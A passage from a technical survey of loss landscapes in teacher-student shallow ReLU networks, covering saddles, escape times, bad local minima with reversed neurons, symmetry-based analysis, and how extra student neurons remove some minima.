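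**Reduction to planes.** Suppose at least one student lies outside the teacher plane. We claim that both students then lie in the plane spanned by the bisector and the extra direction, with neither leaning towards v₁ or v₂. The perpendicular parts of the two equations imply that the students are on opposite sides of the teacher plane and that the pulls on them point in the same direction. Each pull leans to the same side of the bisector as its student, so if the students lean at all, they lean to the same side.

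The proof then projects the students onto the teacher plane and compares how far each vector leans. For teacher angles in the range of the theorem, the pull on a student leans less than the student does. The first equation expresses w₂ as a positive multiple of the pull on w₁ minus a positive multiple of w₁. Subtracting a vector that leans further leaves one that leans less, so w₂ leans less than the pull on w₁. But the pull on w₂ leans less than w₂ and points in the same direction as the pull on w₁, so w₂ must also lean more than the pull on w₁. This contradiction shows that neither student leans.

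**The planar cases.** In the plane of the bisector and the extra direction, most of the proof shows that the two students must be mirror images of equal length. This leaves one equation for one angle, and its only solution gives the mirror-image saddles. At these saddles, the loss has negative curvature in the direction that moves one student towards v₁ and the other towards v₂. In the teacher plane, each student has a length and an angle, so the critical points solve four equations in four unknowns. The only solutions are the global minima and the three kinds of saddle on the bisector line.

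### Training from a small start

Even on a surface without bad minima, gradient descent can slow down near saddles. Li and colleagues show that on this surface, gradient descent from a small initialization goes almost directly to a saddle.

Near the origin, the teacher's contribution to a student's gradient does not depend on the student's length, and each student affects the other's gradient in proportion to its own length. Two very short students therefore move almost independently. A student turns at a speed proportional to one over its length, so it turns long before it grows. It turns towards the bisector because, among neurons of length 1, the one along the bisector has the largest average product with the teacher's output. For perpendicular teacher vectors, this average is 0.755 along the bisector and 0.659 along v₁.

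Once both students point along the bisector, with lengths r₁ and r₂, each length grows at the rate

(r₊ − r₁ − r₂)/2

The total length approaches r₊ exponentially, while the difference between the lengths stays constant. Students that start with small, similar lengths end up near the saddle where both lie along the bisector with length r₊/2. With perpendicular teacher vectors, the risk has by then fallen by 87%, from about 0.659 to 0.089, although neither student has begun to specialize in one teacher neuron.

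At this saddle the risk curves downward only when the students move apart. The direction that moves them apart within the teacher plane, one towards each teacher vector, has an eigenvalue of −4 sin(α/2)/(πr₊), or −0.596 at 90 degrees. Any direction that moves them apart perpendicular to the plane has an eigenvalue half that size. At 90 degrees, a small separation within the plane therefore grows roughly like e^(0.596t) and usually dominates the perpendicular separations, which grow roughly like e^(0.298t).

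The Hermite expansion of the teacher's output explains why the student neurons align with the bisector of v₁ and v₂ before they separate. The bisector appears in the first-degree term, which is determined by the sum of the teacher's vectors. The direction that separates v₁ from v₂ first appears in the second-degree term, which has a much weaker effect on a random start in high dimension. This order depends on the teacher neurons having equal output weights, because with unequal weights the separating direction already appears in the first-degree term.

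Tian had analysed a special case with any number of perpendicular teacher vectors. If all the students start at the same point along the teacher vectors' sum, gradient flow converges to a saddle. If each student instead starts slightly closer to its own teacher vector, all by the same amount, they all reach their teachers, however small that amount is. Choosing these starting points requires knowing the teacher vectors. For two neurons, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from every starting point outside a set of zero volume, whatever the scale of the weights.

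That theorem gives no speed. For the time needed to leave the bisector, they need a more structured start:

- Both vectors are short and of comparable length.
- Both have a positive component along the bisector.
- Their components along the separating direction have opposite signs and differ by at least about r/√d, where r is the average length.

Let a be that difference, and let μ be the size of the in-plane eigenvalue, 0.596 for perpendicular teacher vectors. The time until the students have moved a small fixed distance from the bisector line is then

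(1/μ) log(1/a) − log(1/r)

up to a bounded error that does not depend on d. A random vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so a is typically about r/√d. If r also shrinks like a power of d, faster than 1/√d, the escape time grows in proportion to log d. Going from a thousand input dimensions to a million only doubles log d.

Independent Gaussian starting weights of small enough scale satisfy these conditions with constant probability, but not with high probability, because the sign conditions alone exclude seven out of eight random starts. Li and colleagues ran five simulations for each setting from random starts with standard deviation 10⁻⁴. The escape time grew by about half of log d, as their formula suggests for starts of fixed scale, and the time from escape to the global minimum hardly depended on d. They list a high-probability bound on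 the escape time from a random start as an open problem.

### One shared filter with trained output weights

Du and colleagues train both the filter (the weight vector shared across patches) and the output weights a₁, …, aₖ of the k patches in Brutzkus and Globerson's patch network. The teacher has the same form, with filter v and output weights a₁*, …, aₖ*. Because the output weights can absorb the filter's length, Du and colleagues normalize the filter to length 1. Let v also have length 1, let φ be the angle between the two filters, let a and a* be the vectors of output weights, and let S and S* be the sums of their entries.

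Different patches are independent, so the average product of two neurons on different patches is 1/(2π), whatever their directions. Neurons on the same patch follow the pair formula. With g(φ) = sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ, the risk is

L = (1/4π) [ (π − 1)(|a|² + |a*|²) − 2(g(φ) − 1) a·a* + (S − S*)² ]

The derivative of the population risk with respect to φ, the angle between the filter and the teacher's, is (1/2π)(π − φ) sin φ times a·a*. Gradient descent therefore turns the filter towards the teacher's when a·a* is positive, and away from it until φ reaches 180 degrees when a·a* is negative. If the output weights are fixed at the teacher's values, a·a* is always positive, so gradient descent cannot get trapped at 180 degrees.

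At 180 degrees the risk is a convex quadratic in a, with a single minimum. If a·a* is negative at that minimum, the point is a bad local minimum of the whole surface, because turning the filter back or changing a raises the risk. For example, when the teacher's output weights sum to zero, the minimum is at a = −a*/(π − 1). The student's filter and output weights then both point opposite to the teacher's, and its output weights are smaller. Its risk is 0.133|a*|², not far below the 0.170|a*|² of a student that outputs zero.

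Solving for a in general shows that a·a* is negative at this point exactly when

S*²/|a*|² < (k + π − 1)/π

The teacher therefore creates a bad minimum when its output weights largely cancel, but not when they nearly all agree. The ratio reaches its maximum, k, when all the teacher's output weights are equal.

Despite the bad minimum, Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the global minimum if, at the start, φ is below 90 degrees, a·a* is positive, and |S| is at most |S*|. They draw the filter's direction at random and draw a uniformly from a ball of radius |S*|/√k, which guarantees the condition on S. The other two conditions hold independently, each with probability 1/2, so a single run succeeds with probability at least 1/4.

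Independent restarts raise this probability, and with ten runs the chance that at least one succeeds is at least 94%. In the first version of the paper, from December 2017, Du and colleagues point out that three more runs after the first are enough to guarantee success. These runs reuse the same random filter and output weights but flip the sign of the filter, the output weights, or both. Exactly one of the four combinations has φ below 90 degrees and a·a* positive, except for ties, which have probability zero. The radius of the ball depends on the unknown teacher, but if every run fails, one can halve the radius and try again.

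If S*² is small enough compared with |a*|², one of the four sign combinations leads gradient descent to the bad minimum with high probability over the random draw. Gradient descent therefore converges to the bad minimum from a constant fraction of random starts.

Du and colleagues measured how often this happens, using patches of 6 inputs and 5,000 random starts per setting. The table gives the share of runs that reached the global minimum for several values of S*²/|a*|², along with the threshold above which the formula predicts no bad minimum.

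| Patches k | Bad minimum disappears above | Ratio 0 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 9 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 8.6 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 49 | 16.3 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 32.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The success rate is at least one half in every setting, which is twice the proven lower bound. It reaches 1 close to where the bad minimum disappears. For k = 49, it reaches 1 slightly earlier, at a ratio of 16, where the bad minimum still exists but a·a* is barely negative.

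Successful runs are slow at first because the filter turns at a rate proportional to a·a*, which is small at a random start. In a run with 20 patches of 25 inputs, the angle and the error in the output weights fell slowly for about 200 steps and then shrank exponentially.

Mixed signs also prevented students from converging to the teacher in Tian's simulations of fully connected networks, where each neuron has its own weight vector. The students' output weights were fixed at the teacher's exact values, but the students converged only when all of those weights were positive.

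## Wider networks: bad minima of the population risk

In the standard problem with one or two hidden neurons, Gaussian inputs and a well-behaved teacher rule out bad minima. For wider networks, Gaussian inputs and realizable labels are not enough to rule them out in general. Safran and Shamir proved that, for every width from 6 to 20, the population risk has bad minima when the student is as wide as the teacher and the teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal.

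### A minimum with one reversed neuron

The smallest example has six neurons. Gradient descent reached it in three of 1,000 runs, and the three end points were the same up to reordering. Five of the student's neurons are each close to a different teacher vector. Each has a component of 0.99 along its own teacher vector, 0.31 along the one left over, v₁, and −0.05 along the other four. The sixth neuron points mostly away from v₁, at an angle of about 140 degrees. Its component is −0.60 along v₁ and 0.22 along each of the other teacher vectors. The risk is 0.025.

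The even-linear split of the risk explains how a neuron can get stuck like this. Flipping a neuron from w to −w changes only the linear part, through the sum of the student's vectors. Suppose the student is a copy of the teacher and we flip one neuron from v₁ to −v₁. The even part is still zero, but the sum is off by 2v₁, so the risk is 4/8 = 1/2. The other neurons can correct the sum by each adding a small share of the missing 2v₁, which raises the even part only slightly.

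In the six-neuron minimum, the student almost matches the linear part of the teacher. The student neurons' components along v₁ add up to 0.94, and those along each other teacher vector add up to 1.01, while the teacher's add up to 1 along each of these vectors. The mismatch in the linear part contributes only about 0.0005 of the total risk of 0.025.

Once the sum is right in a wide network, flipping the reversed neuron to v₁ while the others stay fixed would overshoot the sum and raise the risk to about 1/2. Shrinking it to zero would raise the risk to about 1/4. Huang and colleagues describe the same mechanism as compensation, in which the aligned neurons offset the reversed neuron's error until the gradient vanishes.

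The mechanism works only if the activation function has an even part. For an odd function such as erf, reversing a neuron negates its whole output, and adjusting the sum of the vectors cannot correct this. In a few runs with 12 erf neurons, Huang and colleagues found minima with no reversed neurons. Reversed neurons did appear with leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative arguments.

### The computer-assisted proof

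Safran and Shamir could write down the gradient but could not solve for its zeros. They therefore let gradient descent find a candidate and then proved that a true minimum lies next to it. The proof needs three numbers at the candidate point w:

- ε, an upper bound on the length of the gradient
- λ, a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which must be positive
- B, an upper bound on the third derivative in any direction, at w and at all points near it

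Taylor's theorem then says that moving a distance t from w in any direction changes the risk F to at least

F(w) − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

At distance t from the centre, the gradient term lowers the risk by at most εt, while the curvature term raises it by at least λt²/2. If ε is tiny, the increase exceeds the decrease once t is slightly more than 2ε/λ, which is still too small for the cubic term to matter. Every point on a sphere of about that radius therefore has a higher risk than the centre. Because the risk is continuous, it has a lowest point in the closed ball. This point cannot be on the surface, so it is in the interior and is a local minimum.

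Safran and Shamir show that this minimum is bad by bounding how much the risk can change within the ball. For six neurons, the ball has radius 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ and the risk at the minimum is at least 0.02508, so the minimum cannot be global.

The three bounds are hard to make rigorous because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results. Safran and Shamir used software that guarantees as many digits as requested. For λ, they first computed the eigenvalues in ordinary arithmetic, then bounded the total error exactly and subtracted that bound. The bound B depends on the size of the ball, which itself depends on B, so they fixed a generous radius first, computed B for that ball, and checked that the resulting radius was smaller. They also checked that no student neuron could be zero and no two could coincide inside the ball, since the third derivative may not exist at such points. Verifying one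 candidate took anywhere from less than a minute to a few hours.

Safran and Shamir proved that the minima exist for each width at which they checked a candidate. Yun and colleagues call this result empirical, but that describes only the search for candidates. The result does not cover widths above 20, and the search produced no candidates for fewer than six neurons, because gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum.

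The theorem extends to any input dimension d above the number of neurons k. Padding the student's vectors with zeros leaves the length of the gradient unchanged. The Hessian gains eigenvalues for the new directions, but these are the same for every added dimension, so checking them once is enough for all d.

The theorem also extends to random teachers. If the k teacher vectors are independent Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, the probability that the surface has no such minimum shrinks exponentially with d. In high dimension, these vectors have almost equal lengths and are almost perpendicular. At d = 10,000, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 0.01. After rotation and rescaling, the risk is therefore a slightly perturbed version of the one in the theorem. The perturbation cannot remove the minimum, because the risk on the small sphere exceeds the risk at its centre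 by a definite amount. The same margin matters for whether such minima survive in a finite sample, which is discussed in a later section.

### How often gradient descent gets stuck

A bad minimum does little harm if training rarely reaches it. Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each width, with a step size of 0.1 and independent Gaussian starting weights of variance 1/k. They counted a run as stuck only if its end point passed the verification above. Huang and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 10,000 starts per width, tracking the overlaps instead of the weights.

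| Neurons | Stuck, Safran and Shamir | Stuck, Huang and colleagues | Average risk when stuck | Average smallest Hessian eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 33.3% | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 54.6% | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 78.0% | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| 17 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.8% | 0.033 | 0.038 |

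The last two columns are from Safran and Shamir. Failure is rare at six neurons and the usual outcome at twenty. These failure rates are for students exactly as wide as their teachers, and adding one or two neurons to the student lowers them sharply.

The networks at these minima still predict the teacher's output fairly accurately. The variance of that output is about 0.34k. Since the risk is half the mean squared error, a student at one of these minima has a mean squared error of about 2.5% of the variance at six neurons and 1% at twenty. This error might go unnoticed if the goal is accurate prediction, but the student fails to recover all the teacher's vectors, because at least one of its own points in the wrong direction.

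### What symmetry determines

The 36 weights of the six-neuron minimum take only five different values. *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* (Arjevani and Field, 2019) explains this pattern through the symmetry of the teacher.

If the teacher vectors are the coordinate axes, the student is a k × k matrix with one neuron per row. Reordering the rows only reorders the neurons, so it does not change the risk. Reordering the columns does not change it either, because this only relabels the input coordinates, which are interchangeable, and the teacher's neurons with them. The teacher is the identity matrix. Applying the same permutation to its rows and columns leaves it unchanged, but reordering only the rows or only the columns changes it.

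Arjevani and Field found that the bad minima reached by gradient descent keep a large part of this symmetry. The six-neuron minimum stays the same under every simultaneous permutation that leaves the reversed neuron in its place. Apart from the full set of permutations, this is one of the largest symmetry groups available, which is why the principle is called "least symmetry breaking". When they doubled the length of half the teacher's vectors, which reduces the teacher's own symmetry, the minima changed as the principle predicts. The principle is an observation about the minima that gradient descent finds, and nobody has proved that every bad minimum must be symmetric.

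Symmetry makes the equations solvable. At a symmetric point the gradient has the same symmetry as the point, so with one neuron singled out it has only five independent entries, whatever the width. Solving for a critical point then means solving five equations in five unknowns instead of k² equations in k² unknowns. In Arjevani and Field (2020), *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network*, the solutions take the form of convergent power series in 1/√k. For the minimum with one reversed neuron, the series begin as follows:

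- The reversed neuron has a component close to −1 along its own teacher vector and about 4/(πk) along each of the others.
- Each remaining neuron has a component close to 1 along its own teacher vector and about 2/k along the reversed neuron's teacher vector.
- The components of the remaining neurons along one another's teacher vectors are about −4/(πk²).

The risk at this minimum is (1/2 − 2/π²)/k, or about 0.297/k, plus smaller terms.

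The even-linear split gives a quick way to see where these numbers come from. To repair the sum, the k − 1 other neurons must supply 2v₁ between them, and equal shares of about 2/k cost least. Each share changes a neuron's even output by about (1/k) times v₁·x, with a sign that depends on which side of zero the neuron's own weighted sum lies. These signs are independent and largely cancel, so the squared changes add up to about 1/k and the risk to 1/(2k). The reversed neuron can remove some of this error by tilting towards the other teacher vectors. If it tilts by c/k towards each, the risk is

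(4 − 8c/π + c²)/(8k)

which is smallest at c = 4/π, where it equals (1/2 − 2/π²)/k. The tiny negative components keep the sum correct after the tilt.

The formula is accurate only for wide networks. At six neurons it gives 0.050, twice the true value.

Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, list minima with other numbers of reversed neurons, for widths of nine and above:

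| Reversed neurons | Risk in wide networks | Copies for each global minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.297/k | k |
| 2 | 0.595/k | k(k − 1)/2 |
| 3 | 0.892/k | k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 |
| k − 2 | tends to 0.182 | k(k − 1)/2 |
| k − 1 | tends to 0.182 | k |
| k | tends to 0.182 | 1 |

When only a few neurons are reversed, each reversed neuron adds the same amount to the risk. The bad minima have multiple copies because any subset of the neurons can be reversed, starting from any of the k! global minima. The bad minima also exist when the output weights are trained, but each then becomes a continuous set of minima with equal risk.

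At the minimum with every neuron reversed, each student vector is, to leading order, −vᵢ plus 2/k times the sum of the teacher's vectors. This keeps the part of vᵢ along that sum and reverses the part perpendicular to it. The student vectors are therefore also perpendicular to one another and of length 1, and they have the same sum as the teacher's. As a result, the terms for p = 0, 1 and 2 in the tensor form of the risk vanish, leaving only terms of order four and above. The limit of the risk is 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.182.

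Gradient descent from the usual random initialization rarely converges to this minimum, but it often converges to the one with a single reversed neuron. Arjevani and Field leave the reason as an open question.

Because the series are formulas in k, one can evaluate them at non-integer widths. The critical point with one reversed neuron is a saddle for small k and becomes a minimum at k ≈ 5.71. This fits Safran and Shamir's experiments, which found no bad minima at five neurons and a barely stable one at six, where the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 0.0047. This result does not rule out bad minima of some other shape at three, four or five neurons.

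### The curvature at good and bad minima

The same symmetry determines most of the structure of the Hessian, a k² × k² matrix that would otherwise be hard to analyse for wide networks. If a set of permutations leaves a minimum unchanged, the Hessian there is unchanged by them too, so many directions share an eigenvalue. Whatever the width, the Hessian has at most 7 distinct eigenvalues if every simultaneous permutation leaves the minimum unchanged, and at most 12 if one neuron is singled out.

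Arjevani and Field (2020) worked out these eigenvalues in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*. At a global minimum, all but about 2k of the k² eigenvalues equal either 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091 or 1/4 + 1/(2π) ≈ 0.409. Most directions with the lower value are small rotations of the whole student that leave the sum of its vectors fixed. The 60-degree rotation in the earlier three-neuron example was a change of this kind. About k eigenvalues grow in proportion to k.

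The minimum with one reversed neuron has almost the same spectrum as a global minimum. When k = 100, the two values above make up 9,800 of the 10,000 eigenvalues at a global minimum. At the bad minimum, 9,505 eigenvalues lie within about 0.003 of one of these values. All the eigenvalues at the bad minimum are positive, which proves that such minima exist at arbitrarily large widths, beyond the 20 neurons of the computer-assisted proof.

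This similarity poses a problem for the idea that flat minima generalize better than sharp ones. On this surface, a measure of flatness based on the Hessian's eigenvalues differs little between good and bad minima. When every neuron is reversed, even the eigenvalues outside the two large groups approach those of the global minimum as the width grows.

### Families of minima and their shares

Huang and colleagues studied the same minima using the overlaps between weight vectors. Their simulated runs ended at a few sharply separated levels of risk. Each level corresponds to a value of k₁, the number of student neurons that point against their teacher vectors, and k₁ = 0 is the global minimum.

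For a teacher and a student with 17 neurons each, only about 13% of 10,000 random starts reached the global minimum. The table gives the shares of the other families. The last column shows the expected shares if each neuron ended up reversed independently with probability 11.3%, a value chosen to match the first row.

| Reversed neurons k₁ | Share of runs | Expected if reversals are independent |
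| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| All other outcomes | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The fit is surprisingly good for a single adjustable number, though it describes the outcome without explaining it. It suggests why training so rarely reverses every neuron, because at 11.3% per neuron the chance of reversing all 17 is about 10⁻¹⁶. On the same assumption, the success rates at other widths imply a reversal probability of about 4% per neuron at width 10 and 14% at width 20. Wider networks would then fail more often both because they have more neurons and because each is more likely to be reversed.

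Changing the training method made little difference at this width. When Huang and colleagues also trained the output weights, 13.2% of runs reached the global minimum, and when they held every student vector at a fixed length, 14.1% did. Forcing the fixed-length vectors to also stay perpendicular to each other removed the separate levels, because the aligned neurons could no longer compensate. But it did not help training. Those runs ended with risks between about 0.18 and 0.30, and none of their neurons matched a teacher vector.

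The equations for the overlaps are exact, but reducing them to 11 relies on an ansatz, an assumed form for the solution in which the neurons fall into two groups, reversed and aligned. Huang and colleagues took this form from their simulations, where the squared lengths of the student's neurons formed two clusters in the proportion k₁ to k − k₁. It matches the symmetry that Arjevani and Field had identified.

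They then solved the reduced equations numerically with Newton's method. The predicted risks agree closely with the levels in the simulations. To test stability, they added small random perturbations to the weights, 20 for each setting, and checked whether gradient descent returned to the same point. These numerical results do not prove that the listed points are minima or that no others exist. For the families that Arjevani and Field cover, their Hessian analysis provides the proof.

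The two accounts disagree about how reversing more neurons affects stability. Huang and colleagues write that the compensation needed grows with the number of reversed neurons until the configuration becomes unstable, but Arjevani and Field prove that the configuration with all neurons reversed is a minimum. Both claims could hold if the configuration were unstable only at some intermediate numbers, but not if it steadily lost stability as more neurons were reversed.

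The levels do not depend on a perfectly regular teacher. Huang and colleagues also drew the teacher's vectors at random in 196, 392 and 784 dimensions. The levels blurred into peaks around the predicted risks, and the peaks narrowed as the dimension grew, as one would expect from Safran and Shamir's result for random teachers.

### Bending a linear neuron into a ReLU

A leaky ReLU returns z when z is positive and (1 − α)z when z is negative. It is linear at α = 0 and the ordinary ReLU at α = 1, so increasing α from 0 to 1 continuously deforms the loss surface of a linear network into that of a ReLU network.

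At the linear end, only the sum of the student's vectors matters, and every student with the right sum has zero risk. Arjevani and Field followed several of the ReLU network's critical points back along this path, including the one with a single reversed neuron. They arrived at particular points in this flat set of solutions. Simpler equations determine these points, which are already close to the ReLU network's critical points. The path therefore connects bad minima of the ReLU network to zero-risk solutions of the linear one. This agrees with the compensation mechanism, in which the student gets the sum right and almost all the remaining error is in the even part.

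In *Nonlinear Dynamics in Optimization Landscape of Shallow Neural Networks* (October 2025), Liu examined whether new critical points also split off from the global minimum as α changes. This can happen only where the Hessian at the global minimum has a zero eigenvalue. For every width of at least four, Liu found such a split at α = 0 and none for α between 0 and 1.

A short argument confirms the second part. At a point of zero risk, the second derivative in any direction is the average square of the first-order change in the student's output. With perpendicular teacher vectors and any nonzero α, every change to the weights alters the output to first order, so all the Hessian's eigenvalues are positive. The argument also rules out the further splits that Liu reports at values of α above 2. Those splits come from a gradient formula whose coefficients do not match those of the loss.

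Liu's analysis covers only critical points that branch off from the global minimum. It does not give the α at which the critical points with reversed neurons turn from saddles into minima.

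## Extra neurons, skip connections and redesigned objectives

Safran and Shamir found that students with as many neurons as the teacher often got stuck in bad minima, but they found no bad minima in students of up to 20 neurons that had two more than the teacher. For some teachers, however, no amount of extra width removes every bad minimum. Adding a linear connection from input to output, or changing the objective, gives stronger guarantees under narrower assumptions.

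### What a new neuron can do

Recall that F(u) is the average product of the student's error and the output of a test neuron u. At a critical point where no student neuron is zero, F(wᵢ) = 0 for every student neuron, because F is proportional to length along any direction and its gradient at wᵢ vanishes. The formula for the risk in terms of F then reduces to

L = −½ Σⱼ F(vⱼ)

If the risk is positive, F must be negative at some teacher vector, and adding a short neuron along that vector lowers the risk. A bad minimum of the standard problem therefore always stops being a minimum once a neuron of length zero is added.

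In simulations, Huang and colleagues added an inactive neuron to a matched student at a bad minimum and repeated their perturbation test. The weights moved away from the minimum instead of returning to it.

But the surplus neurons of a wide student need not be idle. They can also be copies of other neurons. Splitting a neuron w replaces it with αw and (1 − α)w, for some α between 0 and 1. The two parts together compute the same function as w, and the gradient stays zero, so every critical point of the narrow student gives a line of critical points of the wide one. The wide student can also move the two parts in opposite directions, to αw + εu and (1 − α)w − εu, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to w. The parts still add up to w, so the output changes only for inputs close to the boundary where w switches on. The risk changes by

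ε² H(u) / (2α(1 − α)) + terms of order ε³

where H(u) is the second derivative of F at w in the direction u. If H(u) is negative for some u, the split has turned the minimum into a saddle.

Differentiating the pair formula twice shows that the average of H(u) over all directions perpendicular to w is a positive multiple of

S(w) = Σⱼ |wⱼ| sin∠(w, wⱼ) − Σⱼ |vⱼ| sin∠(w, vⱼ)

So if S(w) is negative, splitting w produces a saddle. In two input dimensions, only one line is perpendicular to w, so the sign of S(w) determines whether the split produces a saddle.

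### When splitting is guaranteed to work

Safran and colleagues prove that every bad minimum has at least one neuron whose splitting produces a saddle, for any α, under three conditions:

- The teacher's k vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.
- The student has at most k neurons before the split.
- The lengths of the student's neurons add up to at most k.

The formula for S explains these conditions. Let w be the student's longest neuron. If w has length 1 or more, the other lengths add up to at most k − 1. If w is shorter than 1, so are the others, and there are at most k − 1 of them. Either way, the first sum in S(w) is at most k − 1. The second sum is at least k − 1, because the squared cosines between w and k perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, and a sine is never smaller than its square. So S(w) is negative, except in a borderline case where w points along a teacher vector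 or in the opposite direction.

Safran and colleagues could not prove the condition on the lengths for every minimum. The bound they proved is kn for a student with n neurons. They therefore tested the condition for widths from 6 to 100, using 500 ordinary random starts and 100 starts with very long vectors at each width. Every minimum they reached satisfied the condition, usually with a total just below k. Every neuron at these minima also had a direction with negative H, so splitting any of them would have worked.

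At the global minima, however, the student's error is zero, so F is zero everywhere and the same motion of pulling two copies apart raises the risk only at order ε³. Besides the loss of convexity mentioned earlier, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition also fails near these minima, as Safran and colleagues show. This condition guarantees fast convergence by requiring the squared gradient to be at least proportional to the remaining loss. These problems occur only in directions where the movements of neurons that share a teacher vector nearly cancel, and in most directions the risk still rises quadratically.

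The splitting theorem covers only minima inherited from the narrower student. A wider student can have bad minima of its own, which cause the remaining failures in simulations.

### Bad minima of the wider student

Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied what happens to some of the symmetric families from the previous section when the student has one or two extra neurons. The teacher's vectors are again perpendicular.

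| Reversed neurons at matched width | Matched width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Minimum | Saddle | No such family |
| One | Minimum | Minimum | Saddle |
| All but one | Minimum | Minimum | Saddle |

When all neurons are reversed, adding one neuron turns the minima into saddles, but the negative curvature is weak. In wide networks, the Hessian's negative eigenvalue is about −0.0075, with multiplicity k − 1. When one neuron is reversed, the family still consists of minima after adding one neuron if the teacher has at least eight neurons. Adding two neurons turns all of these minima into saddles with at least k − 2 descent directions.

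Arjevani and Field proved the last result using only the diagonal block of the Hessian that belongs to two of the neurons. This is enough because, by Cauchy's interlacing theorem, the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most the smallest eigenvalue of any block on its diagonal. Symmetry reduced the problem to a 2 × 2 matrix, and in wide networks one of its eigenvalues is about −0.12.

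The first extra neuron lowers the risk at these points only slightly, from 0.297/k to about 0.267/k, and the second barely changes it. The added width helps by creating a descent direction at these points. These results also hold for teachers whose weight vectors are close enough to perpendicular, but they cover only the listed families. Arjevani and Field warn that families with more than one neuron singled out may remain local minima even with two extra neurons.

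Huang and colleagues' simulations suggest that some do. With a 17-neuron teacher and 10,000 random starts per width, the runs ended as follows:

| Reversed student neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
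| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| All other outcomes | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

The first extra neuron raises the success rate more than fourfold, and the second removes almost all remaining failures. At 18 neurons, however, runs with four reversed neurons are slightly more common than at 17, and outcomes outside the listed families are almost five times as common. Huang and colleagues found that the surviving minima are new arrangements in which the extra neuron takes part, rather than minima of the 17-neuron student with an idle neuron attached. The splitting theorem therefore does not apply to them.

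The zero in the second row seems to conflict with Arjevani and Field's proof that the family with one reversed neuron still consists of minima when the student has one extra neuron. Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of this kind either. The papers may be counting differently, since Arjevani and Field label a family by its symmetry, whereas Huang and colleagues count reversed student neurons, and the extra neuron may itself be reversed. Another possible explanation is that gradient descent rarely finds these minima. Arjevani and Field argue that the region from which training reaches them shrinks as they get closer to becoming saddles, and with one extra neuron the minima's smallest eigenvalues are already close to zero.

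Huang and colleagues report a lower figure than 99.63% in a second table, which compares training methods. There, plain gradient descent with 19 neurons succeeds in 77.50% of runs, also out of 10,000 starts, compared with 64.18% for 18 neurons. Training the output weights as well raises the rate at 19 to 99.48%. The 22-point gap between the tables is far too large to be chance, but both figures could be right if the second table counts runs that were still moving slowly past a saddle as failures. Safran and Shamir found no bad minima with two extra neurons, which fits that reading and makes it unlikely that a fifth of such runs end in a bad minimum. Both tables show that adding neurons helps, but the exact success rate at 19 is unclear.

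### A bad minimum at every width

In October 2026, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that for some teachers, bad minima remain however many neurons are added to the student. Their example has two input dimensions and three teacher neurons of length 1, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For every student with three or more neurons, the population risk has a bad minimum at which all the student's output weights are positive. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step.

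At width three the student's neurons are as follows. The last column evaluates the formula for S above.

| Student neuron | Length | Angle | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 320° | −0.15 |
| B | 1.39 | 190° | −0.32 |
| C | 0.60 | 65° | +0.11 |

Neuron C points almost exactly opposite the teacher neuron at 240 degrees, so this minimum also has a reversed neuron. The student's vectors have nearly the same sum as the teacher's, and the linear part of the risk is about 0.0001. The total risk is about 0.004, compared with 0.97 for a student that outputs zero.

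Zimmermann and colleagues follow the pattern of Safran and Shamir's proof, but they bound the curvature from below throughout a small box around the numerical candidate, which guarantees exactly one minimum inside it. The risk there is positive because the teacher's output has a kink along the line where its first neuron switches on, and no student in the box has a kink there, so the two functions differ.

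Splitting C into any number of copies gives a wider student that is also at a local minimum. Since S is positive at C, F curves upward there. If the copies move slightly apart, replacing them with a single neuron that has their total length and average angle does not raise the risk, by Jensen's inequality. The result is a three-neuron student near the original minimum, and its risk is at least as high as the risk at that minimum. Small movements of the copies therefore cannot lower the risk.

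This example is consistent with the results for perpendicular teachers. The three student lengths add up to 2.996, so it meets Safran and colleagues' conditions on length and width, and splitting A or B does produce a saddle, as their theorem suggests. But the theorem guarantees only that splitting some neuron produces a saddle. If splitting even one neuron leaves a minimum, the minimum persists at every larger width. Safran and colleagues found no such neuron in their experiments with perpendicular teachers, but three teacher vectors in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other. Random teacher vectors in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so the planar example is probably not typical of them.

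The theorem also does not establish how often training ends at this minimum, which requires all the surplus neurons to line up with C. A random start scatters them. But some alignment is unavoidable in two dimensions. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that at any critical point with positive output weights, the student's neurons point in at most twice as many directions as the teacher has neurons. With a three-neuron teacher, the neurons of a 1,000-neuron student would point in at most six directions.

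### Adding a linear skip

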